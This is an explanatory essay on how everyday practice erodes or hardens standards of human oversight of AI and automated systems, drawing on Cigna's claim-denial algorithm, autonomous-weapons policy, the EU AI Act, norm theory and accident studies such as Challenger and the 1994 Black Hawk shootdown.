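# How everyday practice changes the standard of human oversight of AI

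## What does adequate human oversight of AI mean?

Human oversight of AI is a person's ability, and actual effort, to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Armies, hospitals, public agencies and companies rely on it where a mistake by the system could deprive someone of money, liberty or life. Spatola (2026) observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for the public sector. The people who write such rules seldom specify how much oversight is enough. They ask for "appropriate", "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, and the people who operate the systems decide day by day what that means.

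In 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off on refusals in batches without seeing patient records, according to former employees interviewed for *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). An algorithm called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) had flagged the claims because the diagnosis did not match the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said; fifty cases took ten seconds. *AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) gives the figures at issue in a lawsuit: about 300,000 refusals in two months, at an alleged average of 1.2 seconds each, with one medical director allegedly rejecting 60,000 claims in a single month. Cigna told ProPublica, the news organisation behind the investigation, that it was "incorrect"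 to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them.

PxDx was a matching algorithm, not a trained AI model, but the doctor who signed off on its results was in much the same position as many people who now review AI output. To make the review adequate, Cigna would have had to decide whether a minute per claim was enough, whether the doctor had to read the file or only open it, how many claims one doctor could take in a day before the reading became a formality, and what should happen when the doctor thought the algorithm was wrong. Counting signatures doesn't settle any of these questions. A careful reviewer of an accurate system would also have a high approval rate, so a better measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops.

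### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human oversight describe a person's role in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, applied them to weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input. The terms are now used well beyond weapons, with "in the loop" meaning that a person must approve each action and "on the loop" meaning that a person can intervene.

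Cigna's doctors were in the loop, the closest position these terms describe. The terms specify a person's place in a process but not how much effort the person makes. Human Rights Watch recognised this problem early and counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of it. A footnote in the same report quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, warning that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Another term for this is nominal review, meaning approval that exists on paper but has little chance of changing the outcome.

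The Pentagon's categories match the loop terms only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which is close to having a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while the operator keeps the power to stop it, which is close to having a human on the loop. Comparing the two sets of terms, Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's broader term "autonomous weapon system" also includes the supervised kind. Calling a weapon "autonomous" therefore doesn't specify whether an operator is supervising it.

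A weapon's engineering also does not settle which category it belongs to. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises it. But an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). If that account is right, users keep the drone under closer human control than its design requires, which suggests that everyday practice does not always reduce checking.

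### Three standards and their open words

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American military standard. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not this phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

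That reason is fair, because a ship's crew facing incoming missiles cannot deliberate like a planning staff with a day to spare. The directive also backs the phrase with some requirements. The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise such judgment, and most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Still, the central duty is to design weapons that allow operators to exercise judgment, and a weapon can meet that requirement even when its operator exercises none. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that US senator Gallego (2026) questioned in a letter to the Secretary of Defense.

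The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigners. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, set out the demand in *Killer Robots* (2013). British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 military doctrine note described the move from human-authorised attacks to firing based on a drone's own sensors as "only a small technical step", and one that could be legal. Article 36 replied that requiring "human control" alone excludes very little, since someone always sets some parameters of a mission. It argued that control is meaningful only when each individual attack meets three requirements. First, the operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been proposed as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human takes a positive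 action to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that meaningful control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread more widely than the requirements that came with it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating it without the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon system, some over its critical functions and some over each strike. Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025, according to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. The United States prefers "judgment" and has repeatedly objected to "control" in multilateral meetings. Harvard's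 International Human Rights Clinic defends "control" as covering both the mental judgment and the physical act. The choice of word matters in practice because an operator can form a sound judgment about a target but have no way to act on it in time.

The third standard is a civilian law, Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act singles out for the danger they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Article 14* comes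 into force on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Set against the questions from the Cigna case, the three texts look like this:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control (2013) | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a review | No minimum | No minimum, though attacks need "timely consideration" | No minimum |
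| What the reviewer sees | A readable interface and feedback on system status | Context, reasons for the suggested target, expected effects | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output |
| Cases per person | No limit | No number, but one weapon must not run several attacks that each need separate thought | No limit |
| Disagreement with the machine | Clear procedures to deactivate functions; supervised weapons must let operators end an engagement | No attack without a positive human act | The person may disregard, override or reverse the output |

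All three do best on what the reviewer should see and worst on time and workload, the two things that went wrong at Cigna if the former employees are right. They give the reviewer the power to override the system, but none explains what the reviewer must do afterward, who is told, or whether a reviewer who overrides often will have to justify the delay.

The AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical standard for oversight. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily traits, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can verify that two people did so, but the rule doesn't say how long either check must take. States are most likely to want such systems in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

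Even definitions that seem precise leave room for interpretation. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't say whether the scattered tanks still belong to the group the commander approved, so the unit that flies the mission will have to decide.

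### Why a person's presence does not settle it

Some of this vagueness would be harmless if people reliably checked what machines gave them, but a classic 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives little reason to assume they do. The review distinguishes two related effects, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means that people monitor an automated process less often when it usually works, especially if other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias affects decisions. People miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow its recommendation despite contradictory information in front of them. The review found both effects in experts as well as novices. Practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

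If that is right, the AI Act's duty to keep people "aware" of automation bias is a weak remedy. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The deploying organisation usually sets the caseload and the deadline, and a warning in the provider's manual doesn't change them.

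People do not defer to machines uniformly. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Paying attention to a score does not necessarily mean following it, and the finding does not show that they followed extreme scores wrongly. But it suggests that a single figure for "reliance on the tool" could hide two different habits in the same office.

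Speed makes adequate oversight harder. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI takes a larger part in identifying military targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Rule, procedure and practice

It helps to distinguish between the written rule, the local procedure and what people do. At Cigna, the three differed. Many American states require medical directors to review patient files, Becker's noted, and Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. The local procedure, however, was a claims system that let a doctor refuse a claim without opening the file. By the former doctor's account, doctors clicked and submitted. This could happen without anyone repealing the rule or breaking the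 procedure, because the procedure allowed the shortcut.

Elsewhere the middle layer is missing. The article on The Cove describes an invented scene in which an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 in the morning and has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. No standard operating procedure exists, so the commander improvises one over the radio, and the strike goes well. According to the article, Australia has in fact yet to publish an operational standard, and its commanders working beside allies in practice follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. If an improvised procedure works once, commanders could easily use it again the next night.

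Changes in everyday practice mostly don't change the meaning of a written rule that specifies a number. If the law requires two confirmations and an office makes do with one, the office is in breach, however long it has done so. Practice has more effect on the meaning of an open-ended word such as "appropriate". Someone deciding whether a review was appropriate will ask what competent reviewers in that position normally do, and the normal amount of review may have halved since the rule was drafted, so people expect less under the same text. A written rule can also be used to show that practice has fallen short of it. In 2025, Courthouse News reported, a federal judge let part of a lawsuit against Cigna go forward, given the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

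Three terms describe how the standard can change. Erosion means that the accepted minimum of checking falls, as when a whole office comes to regard ten seconds of checking as competent work. One reviewer who checks too little does not erode the standard if colleagues still regard that reviewer as lazy. Hardening means that the accepted minimum rises or becomes more difficult to undercut. For example, an army that already asks operators to approve each drone strike would harden its standard by writing that practice into doctrine and adding a software lock. Entrenchment means that an organisation or a lawmaker formally fixes the minimum at whatever level practice has reached, high or low.

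How much a standard demands and how firmly it holds can change in opposite directions. Take an imaginary claims office where doctors once spent about five minutes on each file, though no rule required it. Under pressure of work, they come to spend only thirty seconds. Management then writes a thirty-second minimum into the manual, adds a timer that disables the approval button until that time has passed, and has auditors check the logs. The office now has a firmer standard and better evidence of compliance, but the standard requires only a tenth of the time doctors once spent. If management also bases the daily quota on thirty seconds a file, a doctor who still takes five minutes will fall behind and have to explain why.

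## How can a practice become a norm?

Management at the imaginary claims office set the thirty-second standard by writing it into the manual. In most workplaces, nobody writes the standard down. People review in a certain way for so long that newcomers learn it as the way to do the job, though no one ever proposed or defended it. Scholars of international relations, who have long studied norms about weapons, disagree about whether a norm can form this way.

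### Norms that somebody argued for

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the field's standard account of norms, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Norms differ from other rules in having what Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness", meaning that people who share a norm think others ought to follow it and disapprove of those who don't.

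Finnemore and Sikkink argue that somebody has to build a norm, and they divide its life cycle into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct, persuade a first group of states to adopt the norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, which they call a cascade, other states imitate the first group, partly under pressure to conform and partly for the sake of their reputation. They report that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In the last stage, people internalise the norm and stop discussing it. Women's suffrage followed this course. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

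The campaign for meaningful human control looks like the first stage of this cycle, with Article 36 as the entrepreneur. The joint statement of September 2025 had the support of 42 states, a little over a fifth of the UN's members. If that is a fair count, the phrase had not yet reached the point where imitation takes over. A looser version has spread further. In a paper published by the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025), the political scientist Ingvild Bode wrote that the need for a "sufficient level of human control" over the use of force had become a recognised principle in various international initiatives. The life cycle explains well enough how such a phrase spreads, but it is less useful for explaining how a crew or an office then decides what level is sufficient.

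### Norms that grow out of work

Practice theory starts from what people do. Adler and Pouliot (2011), in *International practices*, define practices as "competent performances". A performance can be competent only if somebody can tell a good one from a bad one, so a group that shares a practice has at least a rough standard for it, even if nobody has put it into words. For example, reviewers in the same office can usually tell which colleague is careless, even if their manual doesn't define carelessness.

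In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) used this idea to criticise the life cycle. They argued that scholars had concentrated on publicly debated norms, especially grand ones such as human rights, and had neglected the standards that organisations develop while they design, test and operate their equipment. Norms that people make by open debate and agreement are called deliberative, while those that grow out of how an organisation designs, trains and operates are called procedural. In an army, procedural norms concern matters such as efficiency, obedience to orders and survival.

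Practice can precede public debate by decades, as it did with land mines. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* that armies used anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War on, but public discussion of them began only in the 1970s and the treaty banning them came in 1997. Soldiers presumably had some idea of how to lay mines properly long before anyone campaigned against them, and an account that starts with the campaigners leaves out that period. Practice does not always come first, however. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) discuss blinding lasers, which states banned before the weapons were fully operational.

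The contrast between deliberative and procedural norms mixes up a norm's origin with its content. Bode and Huelss describe deliberative norms, which come from public debate, as concerned with what is morally right, and procedural norms as concerned with what is functionally suitable. But a committee can openly debate an efficiency target, and a crew can become firmly convinced without debate that it is morally wrong to fire on the reading of a single sensor. For human oversight, a norm's origin matters more than its content, because nobody has compared an undebated standard with the alternatives.

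Procedural norms do not always favour less checking. Armies are built around control, and Bode and Huelss mention American programmes for autonomous weapons that the military cancelled after considerable investment. They quote one analyst on a "cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". They nevertheless expected the appeal of speed and the fear of falling behind rivals to outweigh this reluctance. The theory would still hold if this forecast turned out wrong.

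### From a delegated task to an accepted standard

In several publications, Bode and Huelss propose a mechanism that starts with design. Designers decide which part of a job the machine will do. In a weapon, this includes setting the target profile, the pattern of heat, radar, sound or images that the system treats as a target. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but includes more things that nobody meant to hit, so whoever sets it also chooses an acceptable rate of error. Bode and colleagues regard this as a choice about values that is usually treated as engineering. It is also hard to reverse. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode notes that there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use.

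Instructors then train people for the role the design leaves them. The job shifts from finding a target to supervising a system that finds it, and trainees learn how far to trust the system's output and when to step in. The hardware doesn't completely determine this role. The American air defence system Aegis has four modes, as Bode and Huelss note in their book. In the "semiautomatic" mode, a human operator controls decisions about lethal force, while in the casualty mode the system defends itself, on the assumption that the operators are incapacitated. A crew that trains mostly in one mode will probably come to see that mode's division of labour as normal.

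As people use a system, their role in overseeing it becomes routine. The reasons for delegating a task to the system, such as the volume of data or the speed of an attack, also make it hard for a person to intervene, so interventions are likely to be rare. Bode and Huelss quote a 2001 warning by Thomas K. Adams that humans may keep only "symbolic authority" over systems too fast and complex for them to follow.

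A routine looks normal once it has been repeated enough. Bode and colleagues distinguish normality, what is typical or average, from normativity, what people think is right or just. They take the idea partly from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguished norms set by law from norms derived from an average. They consider normality and normativity so closely linked that researchers can separate them in theory but seldom in fieldwork.

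They also use the word "normal" in a different sense, for the patterns that an algorithm treats as ordinary in its data. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, searched mobile phone records for suspicious patterns of movement. It wrongly identified a prominent Al Jazeera journalist in Pakistan as a member of a terrorist organisation, apparently because his investigative trips made his movements look anomalous. That is a serious failure, but a statistical anomaly and a working habit need separate explanations. Whether the standard of review changes depends on the reviewers' habits, even if an algorithm decides which cases reach them.

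In the last step, people come to see what is normal as appropriate. Bode and Huelss describe a spillover from a "logic of consequences" to a "logic of appropriateness". An organisation adopts a method because it works, and in time its members regard the method as what a proper professional does. Their example is the American drone programme, which promised precise strikes and kept American troops out of danger. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". The poll only weakly supports this mechanism, because politicians and journalists had by then argued about drones in public for years, and their arguments may explain the approval as much as routine does.

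A procedural norm of this sort can guide a crew even though it is far from being customary international law, which also requires states to believe that the law demands or allows what they do. Bode and Huelss think that a procedural norm can compete with an agreed principle or change its meaning, and a vague word such as "appropriate" makes the meaning easy to change.

### How diplomats treated the silent norm

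In their book, Bode and Huelss call this process "silent norm-making". States could address such norms openly in the UN group of governmental experts, where they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, compared the group's debates with the practices surrounding existing weapons. She concluded that these practices had reduced people's role in specific decisions to use force, and that this smaller role had come to count as "appropriate" and "normal". Bode and Huelss's evidence for such a shift comes from air defence, and the interpretation of that evidence is open to dispute.

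Bode found that participants in the debates ignored the existing practice, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it positively, but did not scrutinise it. Governments can create such distance through definitions. In 2017, for example, the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Bode and Huelss objected that this arguably excluded the problems of weapons likely to arrive soon. A weapon that picks its own targets by following fixed rules falls outside the definition. If diplomats adopt it, they can debate autonomous weapons without discussing the habits of that weapon's crew.

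Praise and silence probably have different effects. If delegates praise an existing system as a model of responsible control, its operators can claim public approval, and Bode and colleagues expect them to commit more firmly to their practice. If delegates never mention the system, its operators may not notice the omission. The 2024 essay predicts only that the practice is then unlikely to change, a weaker claim than saying that silence validates it. Silence counts as approval only if somebody later uses it that way, for example by arguing that no state ever objected.

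Debate can also work against a practice. Delegates may draw attention to the harm it does, which gives practitioners a reason to rethink it, especially if binding and verifiable rules follow. Or a new rule may conflict with an old practice and both may persist, as when some states adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and others kept their arsenals. Governments seem to have begun looking more closely at how control works. Bode told the European Research Council that many states had become "very invested" in specifying the criteria for human control and in securing it over a system's whole life cycle.

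### When is a habit a rule?

None of this yet shows that a routine has become a norm. Bode and colleagues concede that how normal practice becomes normative needs further, detailed study. Philosophers have studied much the same problem in other settings, and H. L. A. Hart and Cristina Bicchieri each devised a test precise enough to apply to human review of AI.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher Hart distinguished social rules from shared habits. One group may have the habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights, while another has a rule that men take off their hats in church. An observer would see regular behaviour in both groups until somebody broke the pattern. Nobody need criticise a person who stays at home on Saturday, but a man who keeps his hat on meets criticism or pressure that the others consider justified. At least some members of the group must also see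 the rule from what Hart called the internal point of view, treating the pattern as a standard for the whole group and citing it as a reason for what they do and how they judge others. They need not have strong feelings about it.

Bicchieri, a philosopher who also runs experiments, works with expectations. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006) she distinguishes what a person believes others do (an empirical expectation) from what the person believes others think one ought to do (a normative expectation). A social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both expectations. Without that condition, a shared pattern is something weaker. People who would do the same whatever others did have only a custom. People who go along because others do, without supposing that anyone would object if they stopped, follow what Bicchieri calls a descriptive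 norm. The three cases call for different remedies:

| | Why a reviewer stops at twenty seconds | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | The queue leaves no time for more, whatever colleagues do | A shorter queue |
| Descriptive norm | Colleagues do it, and they seem to know how long is enough | Evidence that colleagues take longer |
| Social norm | Colleagues do it and would think less of anyone who didn't | A change in what reviewers believe their colleagues approve of |

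Finnemore and Sikkink note that following a deeply internalised norm may provoke no reaction, because everybody takes it for granted. If nobody comments on the usual behaviour, there may therefore be a very strong norm or none at all. People's reaction, or lack of one, when somebody does the job differently is better evidence of whether a norm exists.

### The newcomer who takes ten minutes

Suppose everyone in a unit spends twenty seconds reviewing each recommendation from an AI system. In eight hours without a break, one reviewer gets through 1,440. A newcomer who takes ten minutes on each gets through 48 in the same time.

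If nobody minds, Hart's test gives no sign of a rule against slow reviews. If colleagues complain, they may only be objecting to the nearly 1,400 extra cases they now have to share, which they would resent under any standard of review. A manager could find out by giving the newcomer a small separate queue that adds no work for the others. Complaints about workload should then stop. If colleagues still say that a competent reviewer doesn't need ten minutes, or that the newcomer shouldn't doubt a system everyone else trusts, they are treating twenty seconds as a standard and faulting the newcomer for exceeding it, which makes it a rule in Hart's sense.

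However, a unit can lower its standard without prohibiting anyone from taking longer than twenty seconds. It is sufficient for colleagues to accept that twenty seconds is enough, which is only a permission. They may then gladly let the newcomer be thorough while seeing nothing wrong with their own pace, so an observer who watches for criticism of the newcomer will miss the permission.

Detecting a permission requires reversing Hart's test, so that the newcomer criticises colleagues for twenty-second reviews. If they look embarrassed and blame the queue, they still accept a higher standard and know that they fall short of it. If they are puzzled or offended instead, the group has probably accepted the lower minimum. If they criticise someone who takes five seconds, that would suggest they now regard twenty seconds as the minimum for a review to count.

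Bode and colleagues write that repeated practice can come to seem normal, increasingly acceptable and perhaps even desirable. The unit's practice could stop at any of these stages. Taking twenty seconds is normal if everyone does it, and acceptable if the group sees nothing wrong with it. It becomes desirable only when the group starts to find fault with people who take longer.

Bicchieri's test requires private interviews. An interviewer would ask each reviewer how long colleagues spend on a case, how long those colleagues think a reviewer ought to spend, and whether the reviewer would slow down if the others did. The newcomer is worth interviewing twice, the second time after a month. A newcomer who has sped up by then because they assume the others know what is safe has picked up a descriptive norm, while one who has sped up to avoid looking incompetent is responding to a social norm,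 or at least to a belief that there is one.

That belief can be wrong about everyone. Each reviewer might privately think two minutes is right while assuming that all the others consider twenty seconds proper, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The twenty-second standard would still be a social norm on Bicchieri's definition, which depends on what people think others expect. The reviewers might even scold the newcomer to keep up appearances. The case is harder to classify by Hart's test, because the reviewers criticize the newcomer but don't accept the standard they cite. Such a norm may be fragile in practice, and a manager could perhaps end it in an afternoon by reading out the anonymous answers at a staff meeting.

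### What outsiders can see

Review times alone, however steady, cannot show whether reviewers are following a norm or just behaving regularly, but their response to a change in conditions might. If the queue halves and reviewers still stop at twenty seconds, workload no longer explains their behaviour. A shared standard becomes more likely, though habit or boredom could also explain it. Appraisal forms and training materials are useful where they give reasons, for instance if a reviewer was marked down for "excessive" checking.

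Excuses are even better evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the explanations the United States gave for continuing to use land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed without an emerging norm against them. Likewise, if reviewers in an office write notes to justify long reviews, the group expects short ones, but if they write notes to justify short reviews, the older, stricter standard still applies, even if most of them don't meet it.

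Outsiders seldom get to read such notes. Armed forces classify how they operate their weapons, and companies keep their internal procedures confidential. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that practices out of public view leave no public argument to study, and recommend interviews and participant observation. Organisations can refuse the access that both methods need, and people may review more carefully when a researcher is in the room. Training manuals leak or reach the public more easily, but they record what instructors teach, not whether operators hold each other to it. An accident inquiry can compel people to explain themselves, but it examines a unit where something has already gone wrong, and that unit may not be typical.

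Secrecy also makes it easy to assume that a routine reflects a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on separating the evidence for a norm from the behaviour it explains. Otherwise, a researcher could infer the norm from the twenty seconds and then use the norm to explain the twenty seconds. Bode and Huelss reject the idea that norms exist independently of behaviour, and they have a point, because a working standard may never be written down. But the claim that a classified unit's routine has become its norm remains a hypothesis until researchers know how the unit treats members who depart from the routine, for example by taking ten minutes instead of twenty seconds.

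## Why do organisations drift from their own rules?

Routines can drift far from the written rules without anyone deciding that they should. Much of what researchers know about this comes from official inquiries into accidents. The three best-known explanations draw on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the shooting down of two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, and a series of industrial and shipping disasters that includes the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. None of these explanations was originally about AI, but each describes how people can check less than they once did and still believe they are doing the job properly.

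### Challenger and acceptable risk

The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against flying. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold would cause the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints, to fail. NASA managers went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. A presidential commission later found that NASA had been flying with O-ring damage for years. Its report left the impression that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken their own safety rules.

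In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalled that she began studying the Challenger disaster as an example of misconduct and abandoned that hypothesis in the thirteenth month. She had examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that they complied with NASA's rules. In 1985, for example, NASA responded to extensive O-ring damage by placing a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which the project manager then waived before each remaining flight leading up to the disaster. The commission that investigated the disaster took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review.

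The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters, and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the first shuttle flight, NASA had acknowledged in a written procedure that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could. The procedure required them to decide before each launch whether that risk was acceptable.

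NASA's staff kept to this procedure while their judgment of what was acceptable changed. Vaughan reconstructed a cycle that recurred from launch to launch. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, treated it as a sign of possible danger, analysed it and officially classed it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle then flew again. The first such decision set a numerical standard for tolerable damage. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent, so engineers judged later damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", she said in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

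The engineers who opposed the final launch had helped make these earlier decisions. Vaughan attributes their agreement partly to their profession, where people expect to trade safety against cost and schedule. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints, because a booster whose parachute failed sank and cost NASA money. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said.

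The evidence also looked weaker at the time than it did afterwards. Engineers would see damage, make a repair and then see none for several flights. Sometimes they traced the damage to circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, they got used to it.

NASA had several safety bodies and a four-level review before each launch, and none of them stopped the flights. Vaughan attributes this to "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide the seriousness of a problem even if nobody conceals anything. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, reviewers spent ten minutes on two pages that left out the contradictory data. External inspectors came rarely and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. Even a conscientious manager who approves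 an AI system's recommendation from a one-paragraph summary has much the same difficulty as NASA's top reviewers.

### The Black Hawks and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane were responsible for both flights. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident to what he called practical drift. His publisher, Princeton University Press, gives his definition as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

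In Snook's account, planners write the rules of a large operation for situations in which all the units depend closely on one another. On most days the units don't, and the full rules seem cumbersome. *The Anatomy of Drift*, from the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, summarises the problem as rules being global and static while tasks are local and dynamic. Each unit therefore adapts the rules to its own work. The adapted version causes no trouble, and with repetition people come to accept it as legitimate. The danger comes on a rare day when the units do depend on one another, because each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

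*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) describes several such adaptations. When an aircraft entered the no-fly zone, the AWACS controller for the route there was meant to hand it over to the controller for the zone. Crews did not do this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed just inside the border and two handovers for a short visit seemed inefficient. On the day of the accident, the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone, but the one controller who knew about them apparently thought they were still near its edge.

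The Army had also adapted its practice. A written order required fighters to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered, but the Black Hawks flew to the town of Zakhu so often that they had an official exception. Nobody had told the F-15 pilots about it. The helicopters also used a different radio frequency from the fighters. The operation's commander had understood this to be a safety measure, since the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighters could have switched off the anti-jamming mode, and their orders listed aircraft for which they should do so, but the list omitted Black Hawks.

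Each arrangement was reasonable for the people who made it, but together the arrangements left the F-15 pilots believing that no friendly helicopters were in the zone and unable to talk to the ones they found.

Snook attributed the failed handover to a broken computer terminal that kept the two controllers from sitting side by side. Leveson and her co-authors disagree, saying that crews normally kept helicopters under the first controller even when the two sat together. Their correction seems to support Snook's larger theory, because it means the failure was a regular habit rather than one day's bad luck.

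Practical drift explains less convincingly why the pilots fired so quickly. They were required to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop them, but they didn't make the report. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative arm of the US Congress, officials of the operation blamed poor discipline among F-15 pilots. A representative of the Air Force's accident board said that making the report "may not have been common practice". But about a week earlier, the director of air operations had reminded fighter pilots of the requirement, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off another interception. If superiors were still correcting the habit, it had not yet become the accepted standard for the whole operation, even if some pilots treated it as one.

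### Steady pressure towards a boundary

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed a more general model. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Within these boundaries, people are free to vary how they do their jobs. Rasmussen compared these small variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a gas.

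Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures move work away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary, whereas random variation alone would not favour any direction. This drift can happen even if no one wants more risk, as long as people keep the variations that save time or money slightly more often than those that use more.

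The safety boundary is also the hardest to see. A company can see its losses in its accounts, and workers notice when they have too much to do. But a hazardous system usually has several defences, so nothing visible happens when someone neglects one of them. How much one person can safely neglect depends on whether people in other departments have kept up their defences, which that person often can't know.

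Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. His diagram of the causes includes equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure from the operations managers and the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, where a different berth changed the docking procedure. These decisions made the ship less stable and encouraged the crew to take unsafe shortcuts. The people responsible worked in different departments and at different times, each trying to be efficient, and probably none of them could see how their decisions combined.

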